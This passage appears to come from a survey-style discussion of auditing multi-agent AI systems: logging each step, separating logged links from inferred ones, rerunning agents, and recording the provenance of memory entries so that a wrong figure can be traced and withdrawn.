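| Did it cite the filing for the $480 million? | Read its message, which shows only what it asserted |
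| Did "rapid expansion" depend on the $480 million? | Run the later agents again with a different figure |
| Does the filing support the $480 million? | Compare the figure with the filing |

A more detailed log wouldn't answer the last two questions. For a system that someone will later have to audit, Wang and colleagues recommend logging each step rather than every token, and putting the remaining resources into the ability to rerun steps and a consistent procedure for judging support. They also recommend scoring logged and inferred links separately, because anyone can reproduce the logged links from the log, while careful annotators may disagree about the inferred ones.

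By this distinction, the "verified" field in Jiao and colleagues' record is an inference, even though its format is fixed. A log can also show which model filled in the field, when, and from which pages. A later agent with access to those pages could then repeat the judgment instead of trusting it.

Such details matter most in long-term memory, where a claim can outlast the team that produced it. Wang and colleagues recommend storing each entry with its source, time, author, supporting evidence, confidence, revision history and a note of how the agent transformed the original material. An entry should also show whether it is a raw observation, an extracted fact or an inference. If someone later discovered that revenue was $408 million, the system could use these links to find and withdraw the 20% growth rate and "rapid expansion" without discarding everything else from that session. None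 of the memory systems in the survey fully supports checking entries against evidence or resolving conflicts between them.
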